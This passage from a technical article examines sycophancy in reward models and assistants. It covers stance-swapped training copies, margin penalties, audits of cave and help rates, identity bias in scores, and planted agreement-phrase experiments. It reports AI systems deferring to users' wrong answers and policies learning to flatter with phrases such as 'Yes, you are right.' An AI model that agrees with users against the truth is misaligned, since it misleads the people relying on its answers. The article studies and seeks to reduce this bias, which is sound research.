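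Bhalla and Gligorić tested six assistants on 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On moral disputes from Reddit, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to frequency ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3. On contested debate questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.65, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero. More certain wording generally raised the scores, and confident imperatives had some of the largest effects, though not for every model.

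The remaining dataset is the most relevant to reward models, because the assistant has to judge which of two responses to a question is better. Every model favoured the response that the user favoured, with average scores from 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.35 for Mistral. Mistral's average would be 0.93 without one wording, "Consider that it's certainly A", which scored 5.97. With 500 prompts, a score above 2.7 can arise only if the model never chose A when nudged away from it. The size of such a score depends mostly on $\tau$, and setting $\tau$ to 0.001 would have reduced this one to about 2.97.

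The score also depends on which answer is the reference. If a model chooses A 90% of the time when nudged towards A and 45% when nudged away, its score is 0.30. With B as the reference, the same behaviour gives rates of 55% and 10%, and a score of 0.74. The difference in log-odds is 2.4 with either reference. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the margin is the log-odds of a choice, so measuring the change in margin across a swap avoids this problem.

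Some of the twins may not be true opposites. Several of the negative scores came from comparing "Isn't it certainly the case?" with "Isn't it certainly not the case?", and it's hard to tell what someone asking the second question believes. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest that confident questions may lead some models to resist the user. Awkward wording could partly explain the negative scores, though clearer tag questions also produced some. A developer who generates swaps by inserting "not" should at least read a sample of them.

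Bhalla and Gligorić leave training on their pairs to future work, but they did reduce the scores by prompting. They gave the assistant ten worked examples of how to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most models close to zero on the debate questions, but it made Claude Haiku disagree with the user even more, with a score of −0.37 for the most confident wordings. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic worked less well and made Llama worse. When they gave Claude Sonnet the worked examples along with real evidence for or against the claims in 100 questions, its answers still responded to the evidence.

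### Checking that the swap is valid

A swap is valid if a careful judge who knows the subject would prefer the same response under both prompts. Adding "I think it's Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital is valid, because the user's guess doesn't change the correct answer. It is harder to tell whether a swap is valid when the user gives reasons. *Pressure, What Pressure?* distinguishes evidence, such as a user's explanation of how the body processes a drug, from pressure, such as "As a doctor, you should agree with me". The developer should keep the explanation in every copy of the prompt and swap only the opinion. To check this, the developer can delete the opinion from the original and reversed prompts and confirm that the remaining text is identical.

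Keeping the evidence can produce odd prompts, such as a user who pastes in an encyclopaedia entry naming Canberra and concludes that the capital is Sydney. These prompts are useful because the evidence conflicts with the user's opinion. *Pressure, What Pressure?* creates such conflicts deliberately. For each question, a language model writes an opinion, its opposite, and a passage of evidence for each. The user always asserts the first opinion, at one of three levels of authority, and the evidence supports it in half the prompts and contradicts it in the other half. To check that the passages conflict, the researchers generate an answer from each with no user pressure and run a classifier that estimates whether the two answers contradict each other. They discard a question if the estimate stays below 0.40 after five attempts. The estimate averaged 0.957 across the 800 questions they kept.

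Some statements sound like opinions but report facts that only the user knows. "I prefer cats" is just a stance if the user asks whether cats are better than dogs, but it matters to the answer if they ask which pet to adopt. If a developer reversed the preference in the adoption question and kept the old label, the reward model would learn to ignore what the user wants. "I don't think the router is the problem, I've already replaced it" also contains a fact that the answer should take into account. Identity swaps cause the same problem when the attribute changes the right answer, which is why Demir and colleagues label each pair as invariant, dependent or agnostic.

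The stance can also be hard to separate from the question. "Why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" implies an opinion through its wording, so a developer can't remove the opinion by deleting a sentence. The developer has to write a new, neutral question, which the original responses may not answer. Swapped datasets will therefore tend to cover users who state their opinions outright, unless someone rewrites the loaded questions by hand and checks that the responses still fit.

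### Responses that mention the user's opinion

If the developer reverses the user's opinion in the prompt but leaves the response "You're right, it's Sydney" unchanged, the reward model can reject the response because it is incoherent, and so learn little about agreement from the copy. The developer can drop such pairs, delete "You're right" from the response under every prompt, or move those words to whichever response now agrees with the user.

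Moving the words can leave the reward model biased towards the user's answer. Suppose the model adds $w$ points for agreeing with the user and $b$ points for the phrase "You're right". In the original pair, "You're right, it's Sydney" gets both bonuses. After the swap, the responses become "You're right, it's Canberra" and "It's Sydney", so the response naming Canberra gets both. Because the phrase and the agreement always occur together, the training data can determine only $w + b$. A reward model with $w = 1$ and $b = -1$ would fit the data perfectly but still favour the user's answer whenever the phrase was missing. Including some pairs without the phrase separates the two effects.

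### Why training on the copies removes the bias

Suppose the score of a response is $r = q + w\,a$. Here $q$ is the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user's stance, $a$ is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is the bonus for agreement. For a preference pair, write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta a$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. The original margin is $\Delta q + w\,\Delta a$. Reversing the stance changes the sign of $\Delta a$ and leaves $\Delta q$ and the label alone, so the pair and its copy together contribute

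$$L(w) = \ell(\Delta q + w\,\Delta a) + \ell(\Delta q - w\,\Delta a), \qquad \ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ only exchanges the two terms, so $L(w) = L(-w)$. The loss $\ell$ is also convex, since its second derivative, $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, is positive everywhere. Convexity means that the loss at the midpoint of $w$ and $-w$ is no higher than the average of the losses at the two ends:

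$$L(0) \le \tfrac12 L(w) + \tfrac12 L(-w) = L(w).$$

The combined loss is therefore smallest when the bonus $w$ is zero. With a quality difference of 2, it is 0.25 at $w = 0$, 0.36 at $w = 1$ and 1.32 at $w = 3$. The same holds for every pair, whatever its $\Delta q$, so a zero bonus also minimizes the loss over the whole dataset.

Without the stance-swapped copies, the loss-minimizing bonus for agreeing with the user depends on how often users are right. This bonus can be positive even when the correct response is always the chosen one. For example, if the quality difference between the responses is 2 and users are right 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at a bonus of about 0.8.

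The symmetry disappears if the developer writes copies in only one direction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which trains assistants, pairs an ordinary question with a version in which the user prefers an incorrect answer. In one example, the user says they like option A, which is 5, before asking for the sum of 2 and 2. If someone trained a reward model on such pairs and marked the correct answers as chosen, each opinionated prompt would contribute $\ell(\Delta q - w)$ to the loss, which keeps falling as $w$ becomes more negative. The neutral prompts would contribute $\ell(\Delta q)$, which doesn't involve $w$, so the reward model could lower its loss by penalising agreement. The original data may contain enough users who are right to prevent this, but reversing every stance guarantees the balance.

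A reward model might shrink its margins whenever the user expresses any opinion. Reversed copies alone wouldn't correct this, but adding neutral copies can. If 80% of the labels favour "Canberra" under each of the three prompts, the best-fitting margin for each is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and any shrinkage raises the loss.

Training may not reach the best value of $w$ identified by the derivation. If all the labels for a question agree, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta q$ grows, and the gradient that would remove the bonus shrinks. With a bonus of 3, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is about 0.72 when the quality difference is 2, but only 0.007 when it is 8. At 8, the reward model ranks both copies correctly by wide margins, so the 6-point difference between those margins adds very little to the loss.

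### Penalising a change in the margin

A developer can instead penalise the difference directly. If $m(x)$ is the margin between two fixed responses under the original prompt and $m(x')$ the margin under the reversed one, the training loss becomes

$$\ell\big(m(x)\big) + \lambda\big(m(x) - m(x')\big)^2.$$

When exactly one response agrees with the user, the margins differ by $2w$, so the penalty is $4\lambda w^2$. This penalty is as strong for an easy pair as for a hard one. The reversed prompt needs no label. In the example where users are right 80% of the time, setting $\lambda = 1$ and using no labelled copies lowers the best bonus from 0.8 to about 0.01. The ranking loss is still needed, because a reward model that gives every response the same score incurs no penalty.

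*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) introduced a penalty of this kind for classifiers that detect toxic comments. The baseline classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Such a classifier computes a number $g(x)$, called a logit, and turns it into a probability with $\sigma$. The paper's method, counterfactual logit pairing, swaps the identity term to make a copy $x'$ and adds $\lambda\,|g(x) - g(x')|$ to the loss. A Bradley–Terry model applies $\sigma$ to the margin, so the direct counterpart is a penalty on the change in margin. A penalty on the change in each response's score would also punish shifts common to both responses, which preference data can't determine and training the policy doesn't need.

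They compared logit pairing with counterfactual augmentation, which gives the copies the original label and adds no penalty. The table gives the average change in predicted toxicity when an identity term changes in a short non-toxic comment. The classifiers trained on swaps of 35 terms, with another 12 single-word terms held out.

| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
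| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Augmentation barely helped, and on a set of artificial non-toxic sentences it increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. The fading incentive described above may be one reason, though Garg and colleagues don't test this. Logit pairing nearly removed the gap, but only for the terms used in training, and it didn't reduce overall accuracy. If reward models behave similarly, one trained to ignore "I think it's Sydney" could still be influenced by "We both know it's Sydney". Developers should therefore vary the wordings and keep some out of training for testing.

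The same experiments show the harm that invalid swaps can do. A classifier should treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is an insult. With $\lambda = 5$, logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and one author judged that 27 of them had a swap that should have changed the label. Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments didn't solve the problem, because the classifier had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the identity terms and so ignored them in toxic comments too. A few invalid stance swaps could likewise affect prompts outside the swapped set. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) keeps logit pairing but selects swaps by whether the terms are interchangeable in the particular sentence.

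### Which label the copies should carry

The symmetry argument requires only that the label stay the same after the swap, not that it be correct, so it applies equally to labels from raters who deferred to the user.

Suppose, for illustration, that raters pick the true answer 95% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong. Without swaps, the reward model learns to score the true answer 2.94 higher than the false one when the user is right (log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94) and 0.85 lower when the user is wrong (log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85). If the developer adds a copy of each example with the user's opinion reversed and the label unchanged, the labels favour the true answer equally often whether the user is right or wrong. The reward model then learns a single margin, which depends on how many of the original users were wrong.

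| Original users who were wrong | Labels that favour the truth | Margin for the truth, whatever the user says |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | +1.52 |
| 50% | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| 80% | 43% | −0.28 |

In the last row, the reward model is invariant to the user's stance but wrong. Before training on the swapped data, it scored the false answer higher only when the user favoured that answer. After training, it scores the false answer higher for every user, including those who know the truth. It would still get a perfect result on a test that checks only whether the margin changes with the user's stance.

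With these figures, the margin turns negative once more than about 69% of the users are wrong. That would be unusual for a whole dataset but not for a single question, and a reward model can learn a different margin for each question. For example, most users who offer an opinion on Australia's capital might say Sydney. Copied labels are therefore most dangerous for popular misconceptions, where it matters most that the reward model resists the user's opinion.

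Penalizing the change in margin doesn't avoid the problem. The penalty requires no labels for the copies, but the reward model still learns from the labels on the originals. A strong penalty makes the two margins nearly equal, and the single margin that best fits the original labels is the one in the table.

Asking the same raters to judge the reversed prompts doesn't help much either. They would again pick the correct answer 95% of the time when the user is right and 30% when the user is wrong, so the reward model would relearn the original bias. Combining these new labels with a strong penalty would give a margin of +0.51 no matter how many of the original users were wrong, because every question would have equal numbers of right and wrong users. That is better than −0.28, but it is positive only because 95% and 30% average more than 50%.

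The label has to come from a source that the user's opinion can't influence. If the correct answer is on record, the developer can use it, as Wei and colleagues did with their classification datasets. Otherwise, raters can judge the two responses under the neutral prompt, and the developer can apply their choice to all three versions. If 80% of them choose "Canberra" when they see no opinion, the reward model learns a margin of +1.39 for every user. Hiding the opinion prevents deference but doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes. If most of them believe that the capital is Sydney, the reward model will learn that too. Using a rater other than the user may reduce sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but it isn't enough, because a rater who can see the opinion may still defer to it.

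A language model can replace the raters, but the developer should hide the user's opinion from it too, since all six assistants in the SWAY experiments leaned towards whichever response the user called better. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* similarly has the assistant answer the question without the user's opinion, then trains it to give the same answer when the user prefers a wrong one. The paper recommends generating fresh answers with the current model, because older ones from a weaker model can pass on that model's limitations and outdated standards. A developer could adapt this method to a reward model by recording its margin under the neutral prompt and training it to keep that margin when the user states an opinion. This would also preserve any errors in the neutral margin.

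These targets also work for questions with no correct answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* uses the answer given without pressure as an anchor rather than a truth label, so it can measure how far the user's assertion moves the assistant on questions of opinion. If neutral raters split evenly on whether cats or dogs are better, the developer should keep both sets of labels, which give a margin of zero under every prompt. A single majority label would teach the reward model a preference that the raters don't have.

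## Tests of existing reward models with swapped users

Auditors give a finished reward model fixed responses to score and check whether the scores depend on what the user believes or who the user is. They don't need the training data, so they can test any reward model they can run. One early audit for sycophancy also examined the human judgements behind the scores.

### An early preference model

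Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written and which agreed more with the user. A logistic regression on these features predicted the rater's choice for 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%.

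Matching the user's beliefs was among the better predictors of which response won, though not always the best, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward margin of only 0.24.

The regression didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did so for the same dataset. The gap in favour of the more agreeable response was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim, but 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. It was also smaller in high-stakes conversations (2.9 points) than in low-stakes ones (12.5 points), although in Chatbot Arena it was larger in high-stakes conversations (16.3 points, compared with 7.8). Part of the older result may therefore reflect agreement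 with users who were right.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which the user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

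The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeing reply was the one that another preference model scored highest out of 4,096 samples. A reward model that valued only detailed, polished writing would also have chosen the agreeing reply.

The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it could reflect either a bias towards the user's view or factual errors in the preference model. The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. A preference model that made the same errors would favour the reply agreeing with the misconception whatever the user said. Because every user stated the misconception, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

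In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When they used the same preference model to pick the best of many sampled responses, it picked fewer sycophantic ones than before. Since only the prompt had changed, mistaken beliefs can't explain all of its earlier choices.

### Caving and helping

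For *One Bias After Another*, researchers at Stanford University tested five reward models with suggested-answer swaps. Four of the models are recent. Three of these are Skywork models, one built on Llama with 8 billion parameters and two built on Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI. The fifth model is older, much weaker and built on DeBERTa.

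The questions come from four multiple-choice sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks). The reward model first scores the options without any user opinion, and the researchers count the question as one it gets right if the correct option scores highest. They then add "I think the answer is…" to the user's message and score the options again. This gives two rates:

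- The cave rate is the share of questions the model got right on which it switches to the user's wrong answer.
- The help rate is the share of questions the model got wrong on which it switches to the user's right answer.

Each cell below gives the cave rate followed by the help rate, in per cent.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 87 / 61 | 55 / 28 | 58 / 44 | 69 / 41 |
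| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 60 / 69 | 35 / 36 | 34 / 19 | 55 / 66 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25 / 35 | 22 / 45 | 20 / 37 | 37 / 57 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 76 / 96 | 50 / 83 | 27 / 70 | 55 / 78 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51 / 50 | 24 / 43 | 12 / 27 | 31 / 36 |

Every model caved on every question set, at rates ranging from 12% to 87%. A model's overall quality doesn't predict its rate well. Skywork-Llama-8B was the most accurate of the five on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, at 89.4%. But it caved on half of the mathematics questions, twice as often as Skywork-Qwen-8B, which scored 85.4%.

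The researchers also measured how often a model keeps a right answer when the user suggests that answer. If a suggestion only added a bonus for agreement, this rate would be 100%, because the bonus would widen the right answer's lead. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes close at 99.6%, so its high cave rates look like a fairly pure preference for the user's answer. Skywork-Qwen-8B keeps 95.9% of its right answers, Skywork-Llama-8B 89.3%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B 84.0% and DeBERTa only 60.2%.

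Some of the caving may therefore come from general instability, in which any added sentence reshuffles the scores. This is most likely for DeBERTa, which did no better than chance in a separate test on pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions. When a model performs at chance, its correct answers are mostly luck, so we should expect it to lose many of them after any change to the prompt.

Both rates measure only switches between answers, so they miss changes in margin too small to alter the ranking. The answers were also short and checkable, and the suggestion always took the same form.

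### Removing a direction for agreement

The same researchers tried to correct the bias without retraining. A reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal state $h$, from which the last layer computes the score. The researchers averaged the internal states for responses that agree with the user's suggestion, did the same for responses that disagree, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction $p$ that represents agreement. They then removed the part of each internal state that lies along this direction:

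$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the last layer is linear, with weights $v$, this lowers each score by $(p^\top h)(v^\top p)$. When the reward model rewards agreement along $p$, a response's score drops more if its internal state $h$ has a larger component along $p$.

The method substantially reduced several other biases, including ones about length and expressions of uncertainty. For sycophancy the results were mixed. These are unweighted averages over the four question sets, in per cent:

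| Reward model | Cave rate before | Cave rate after | Help rate before | Help rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 | 64 | 44 | 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 | 35 | 47 | 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 | 18 | 44 | 26 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 | 50 | 82 | 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 | 24 | 39 | 27 |

The cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the help rate fell in all 17 of those. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Qwen-8B had the largest reduction in caving, from 37% to 16% on BigBench, but its help rate also dropped, from 57% to 17%. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures in mathematics, with its cave rate rising from 76% to 89% and its help rate falling from 96% to 28%.

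*One Bias After Another* classes sycophancy as a bias that resists linear correction, partly because of this trade-off. The trade-off alone is weak evidence, because even a perfect linear correction would produce it. If the bias were a fixed bonus for agreement, stored along a single direction, removing it completely would make the reward model ignore the user's suggestion, so the model would never switch to a wrong answer or to a right one. The stronger evidence for resistance is that cave rates of 18% to 64% remained after the correction.

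The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the models' internal states to distinguish agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 across the five models. Classifiers that separated long responses from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00, and removing one direction from the internal states brought most of these scores much closer to 0.5.

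The length classifier detects length, whereas the sycophancy classifier has to detect whether the user is right, which depends on the answer to each question. Agreement may therefore still have its own direction in the internal states, despite the sycophancy classifier's poor scores. But those scores suggest that the internal states don't clearly distinguish helpful agreement from sycophancy, which would explain why removing that direction also affects helpful agreement.

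### Why the cave rate needs the help rate beside it

A contrarian reward model, which always scores the user's answer lowest, and an invariant one, which ignores the user, both have a cave rate of zero. We can tell them apart by measuring how often they keep a right answer that the user also suggests, which the invariant model always does and the contrarian model never does. Both have a help rate of zero, so we should expect a successful stance swap to lower the help rate. The drop counts as a loss when the model still caves.

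How much this matters depends on how often the users are right. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy with no suggestion, $u$ the share of users who suggest the right answer, $c$ the cave rate and $h$ the help rate. Assume that users' errors are unrelated to the model's, that the model keeps every right answer the user suggests, and that it stays wrong whenever both are wrong. Its accuracy with suggestions is then

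$$a - a(1-u)c + (1-a)uh.$$

The second term counts right answers lost to wrong users, and the third counts wrong answers corrected by right users.

If AllenAI-Llama-8B is 70% accurate without suggestions and defers at its average rates, deference raises its accuracy to 82% when 80% of users are right. The linear correction brings accuracy back down to 70%, because it removes most of the help from correct suggestions and almost none of the caving to wrong ones. When half the users are right, the correction lowers accuracy from 64% to 57%. Under the same assumptions, it raises Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy only if fewer than about half the users are right. The correction would look like an improvement in both models if judged by cave rates alone.

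This formula omits a drawback of high accuracy that comes from deference. A reward model that scores the right answer highest because the user suggested it will train the policy to repeat users' suggestions, including wrong ones. Users who suggested the right answer gain nothing they didn't already have. So neither a high help rate nor a low cave rate is a sufficient target. A reward model meant to ignore the user's stance should have both rates close to zero and high accuracy when the user makes no suggestion.

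### Identity sentences in the response

Auditors who test the effect of identity must also decide where to state it. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put it in the response. They trained ordinary reward models on unmodified public preference data, then added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of the answers. This is the response edit mentioned earlier, which leaves the user unchanged.

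The first measure, auto-influence, compares two copies of the same answer with different prefixes. An unbiased model should prefer each copy half the time. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on a legal-advice forum preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." to "I am white." about 79% of the time. It also preferred answers with almost any identity sentence to the same answers without one. The version with "I am a woman." beat the unmodified answer in about 99% of comparisons.

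These high rates are a poor measure of the size of the bonus, because the two answers are otherwise identical and even a tiny difference in score decides the winner. The second measure, cross-influence, is more informative here because it adds the prefixes to answers of different quality. The same model normally picked the better answer 79% of the time. Adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, and swapping the two sentences raised it by 5.8. When both answers began with the same sentence, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The bias could therefore reverse some rankings, but answer quality still determined most of them.

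Kumar and colleagues found similar effects in seven models with between 350 million and 13 billion parameters, all trained on the same forum data. Averaged over pairs of prefixes, the preference rates were 36 to 48 percentage points away from an even split for gender and 32 to 48 points for race. They conclude that the bias probably comes from the preference data. That is plausible, but besides the preference data and the architecture, the bias could also come from the large collections of text on which all seven models were pretrained.

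Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that users don't normally write like this, and they treat the prefixes as a diagnostic. The prefixes may also seem relevant on a forum, where people often say who they are before giving advice. We can't infer from a preference for them how the reward model would treat a woman who asks the question.

### Identity in the prompt

Demir and colleagues put the identity in the prompt and kept the response the same. They used the prompts for which race or gender does not change what a good response contains, such as a request for cooking instructions. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from a small language model. They scored every response with Skywork-Qwen-8B, once under its original prompt and once under the swapped prompt. They kept only the responses that their swapping rules left unchanged, which excluded any that contained words such as "she" or "father".

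| Swap | Average score under the white or male prompt, minus score under the other | Same, for responses written for the white or male prompt | Same, for responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

The reward model scored the same response about 0.24 higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. It did so in 69% of the comparisons for race and 74% of those for gender. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite, with "I am black." and "I am a woman." scoring higher. Their audit used a different reward model and put the identity in the response instead of the prompt, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. The reversal does mean that testing phrases in the response can't replace swapping the user.

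The last two columns separate the shift into two parts. Write $k$ for a constant preference for the white or male prompt, and $b$ for a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. A response written for the white prompt gains both when the model scores it there, and one written for the black prompt gains $k$ but loses $b$:

$$k + b = 0.331, \qquad k - b = 0.153.$$

Solving these gives $k \approx 0.24$ and $b \approx 0.09$ for race. The same calculation for gender gives $k \approx 0.23$ and $b \approx 0.15$.

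The constant part cancels in GRPO, as explained earlier, but the bonus does not. If one response was written for the male prompt and another for the female prompt, changing the prompt from female to male shifts the margin between them by $2b$, or about 0.29 points, in favour of the response written for the male prompt. For race, the shift is about 0.18 points. The reward model therefore fails the equal-margins test, and training against it would encourage the policy to answer users differently depending on their gender or race.

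A movement of 0.29 is small on this model's scale. *One Bias After Another* reports that the same model scores chosen responses an average of 10.7 points above rejected ones on RewardBench2, where the better response is meant to be clear. The bonus would matter more among responses of nearly equal quality, which are common when one policy writes all of them.

The two averages may also hide some of the bias. The race swap changed a response's score by an average of 0.51 points when the sign of the change is ignored, about twice the average signed shift of 0.24, so shifts in opposite directions must have partly offset each other. If the size of the shift varies mainly between prompts, the variation cancels during training, as a constant shift does, but variation between responses to the same prompt doesn't cancel. The published averages don't separate these two kinds of variation.

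Skywork-Qwen-8B also had the lowest average cave rate of the five models in the Stanford audit. A reward model can therefore resist a user's suggested answer better than other models do and still react to the user's race or gender, so auditors need to test opinions and identities separately.

### From an audit to a trained policy

An audit can measure whether and how much a reward model's scores change with the user on responses the auditor picked, but training depends on the responses the policy produces. Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 preference model to select responses and for training, and its effects there show how much audit results and training results can differ.

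In one experiment, a model was prompted to agree with users' misconceptions, and 4,096 responses were sampled for each misconception. An ideal selector that always preferred the truth would still have chosen a sycophantic response for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because none of the responses sampled for those were truthful. The Claude 2 preference model chose a sycophantic response for about 75%, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions it chose a sycophantic response when a truthful one was available.

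When the researchers sampled from the model without asking it to be sycophantic, using the same preference model to choose the best of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to slant its feedback towards the user's taste. No one could have predicted these opposite results from the 95% and 45% figures alone.

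An audit also can't measure how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from its reward model. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. They argue that reinforcement learning should have removed this sycophancy if the preference model strongly disfavored it, but the sycophancy remained. A reward model whose scores don't depend on the user's stance might not remove it either, unless it scores correct answers enough higher to change the policy's answers.

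## Experiments that plant an agreement phrase in the training data

An auditor can measure a reward model's bias but usually can't trace it to a particular feature of the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. They add a phrase such as "Yes, you are right." to most of the chosen responses in a preference dataset and train a reward model on the result. They know how often the phrase appears in the better response and that it adds nothing to the answer, so they can test whether a new training method stops the model from rewarding the phrase.

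Suppose exactly one response in each pair contains the phrase, and that response is the chosen one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only the phrase would give it a bonus of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39 points. A model that can also judge the answers gives the phrase a smaller bonus, as it does for agreement in the earlier example of users who are right 80% of the time.

### Matching scores across groups of responses

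Wang and colleagues planted a phrase to test their causal reward model. They accept that counterfactual copies would be the ideal training data but consider them hard to obtain, since a response of length 100 can't easily be turned into an equivalent one of length 50. Reversing a stated opinion is much easier. Wang and colleagues instead use ordinary data and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently for responses with and without the spurious feature.

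Their penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions of scores $P$ and $Q$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(t)]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of functions whose size a kernel limits. The formula searches for the function whose average differs most between the two groups. With a Gaussian kernel $k(s,t) = e^{-(s-t)^2/2}$, which is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they separate, the answer is

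$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)],$$

with $s, s'$ drawn independently from $P$ and $t, t'$ from $Q$. If every response with the phrase scores 3 and every other response scores 2, the result is 0.79. If half the responses with the phrase score 1 and half score 3, while all the others score 2, the averages match but the result is still 0.35. The penalty therefore detects differences that a comparison of averages would miss.

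A phrase is either present or absent, which gives two groups. For a feature with many values, such as length, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into $M$ bins and add up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper introduces the penalty on the model's internal representation, but the final objective uses scores. The unconditional version puts chosen and rejected responses in the same bins, while the conditional version compares bins separately within each group.

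### Why the conditional penalty suits a planted phrase

Suppose a reward model gives chosen responses an average of $d$ points more than rejected ones for their quality, and adds $w$ points for the phrase. If the phrase is on the chosen response in 80% of pairs and on the rejected one in the rest, the average score of responses with the phrase exceeds that of the others by

$$(0.8 - 0.2)\,d + w = 0.6\,d + w.$$

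With $d = 2$, an unbiased model ($w = 0$) has a gap of 1.2, which the unconditional penalty treats as bias. The model can close the gap by subtracting 1.2 points for the phrase or by distinguishing less between good and bad responses, but neither is the intended correction.

Among the chosen responses, the gap between those with and without the phrase is just $w$, and the same is true among the rejected ones. The conditional penalty therefore does not affect $d$ and is smallest when the bonus $w$ is zero. This works because the researchers add the phrase at random after the labels are fixed, so the label determines where the phrase goes. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional condition from a causal graph with the opposite direction, in which the spurious feature influences the rater's choice.

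### The sycophancy experiment

The dataset contains 1,727 examples. In each prompt, the user asks a question and suggests an answer, which is always correct, but says they aren't really sure. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses, together with HH-RLHF data to increase the volume. They then trained the reward models and used each to train a policy for two epochs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. They sampled 50 responses to each test prompt from the trained policies and searched them for the phrase.

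| Reward model | Test prompts on which all 50 responses used the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

These are averages over three PPO runs. The conditional version did best, as expected from the argument above. The unconditional version's result is harder to interpret. A reward model that subtracted points for the phrase should have nearly eliminated it, whereas one that gave all responses similar scores would have left the policy close to its initial behavior. The weaker reduction fits the second case better, but the penalty may have been too small to remove the bonus for the phrase. Wang and colleagues tried penalty coefficients from 0 to 10 and report one result for each version.

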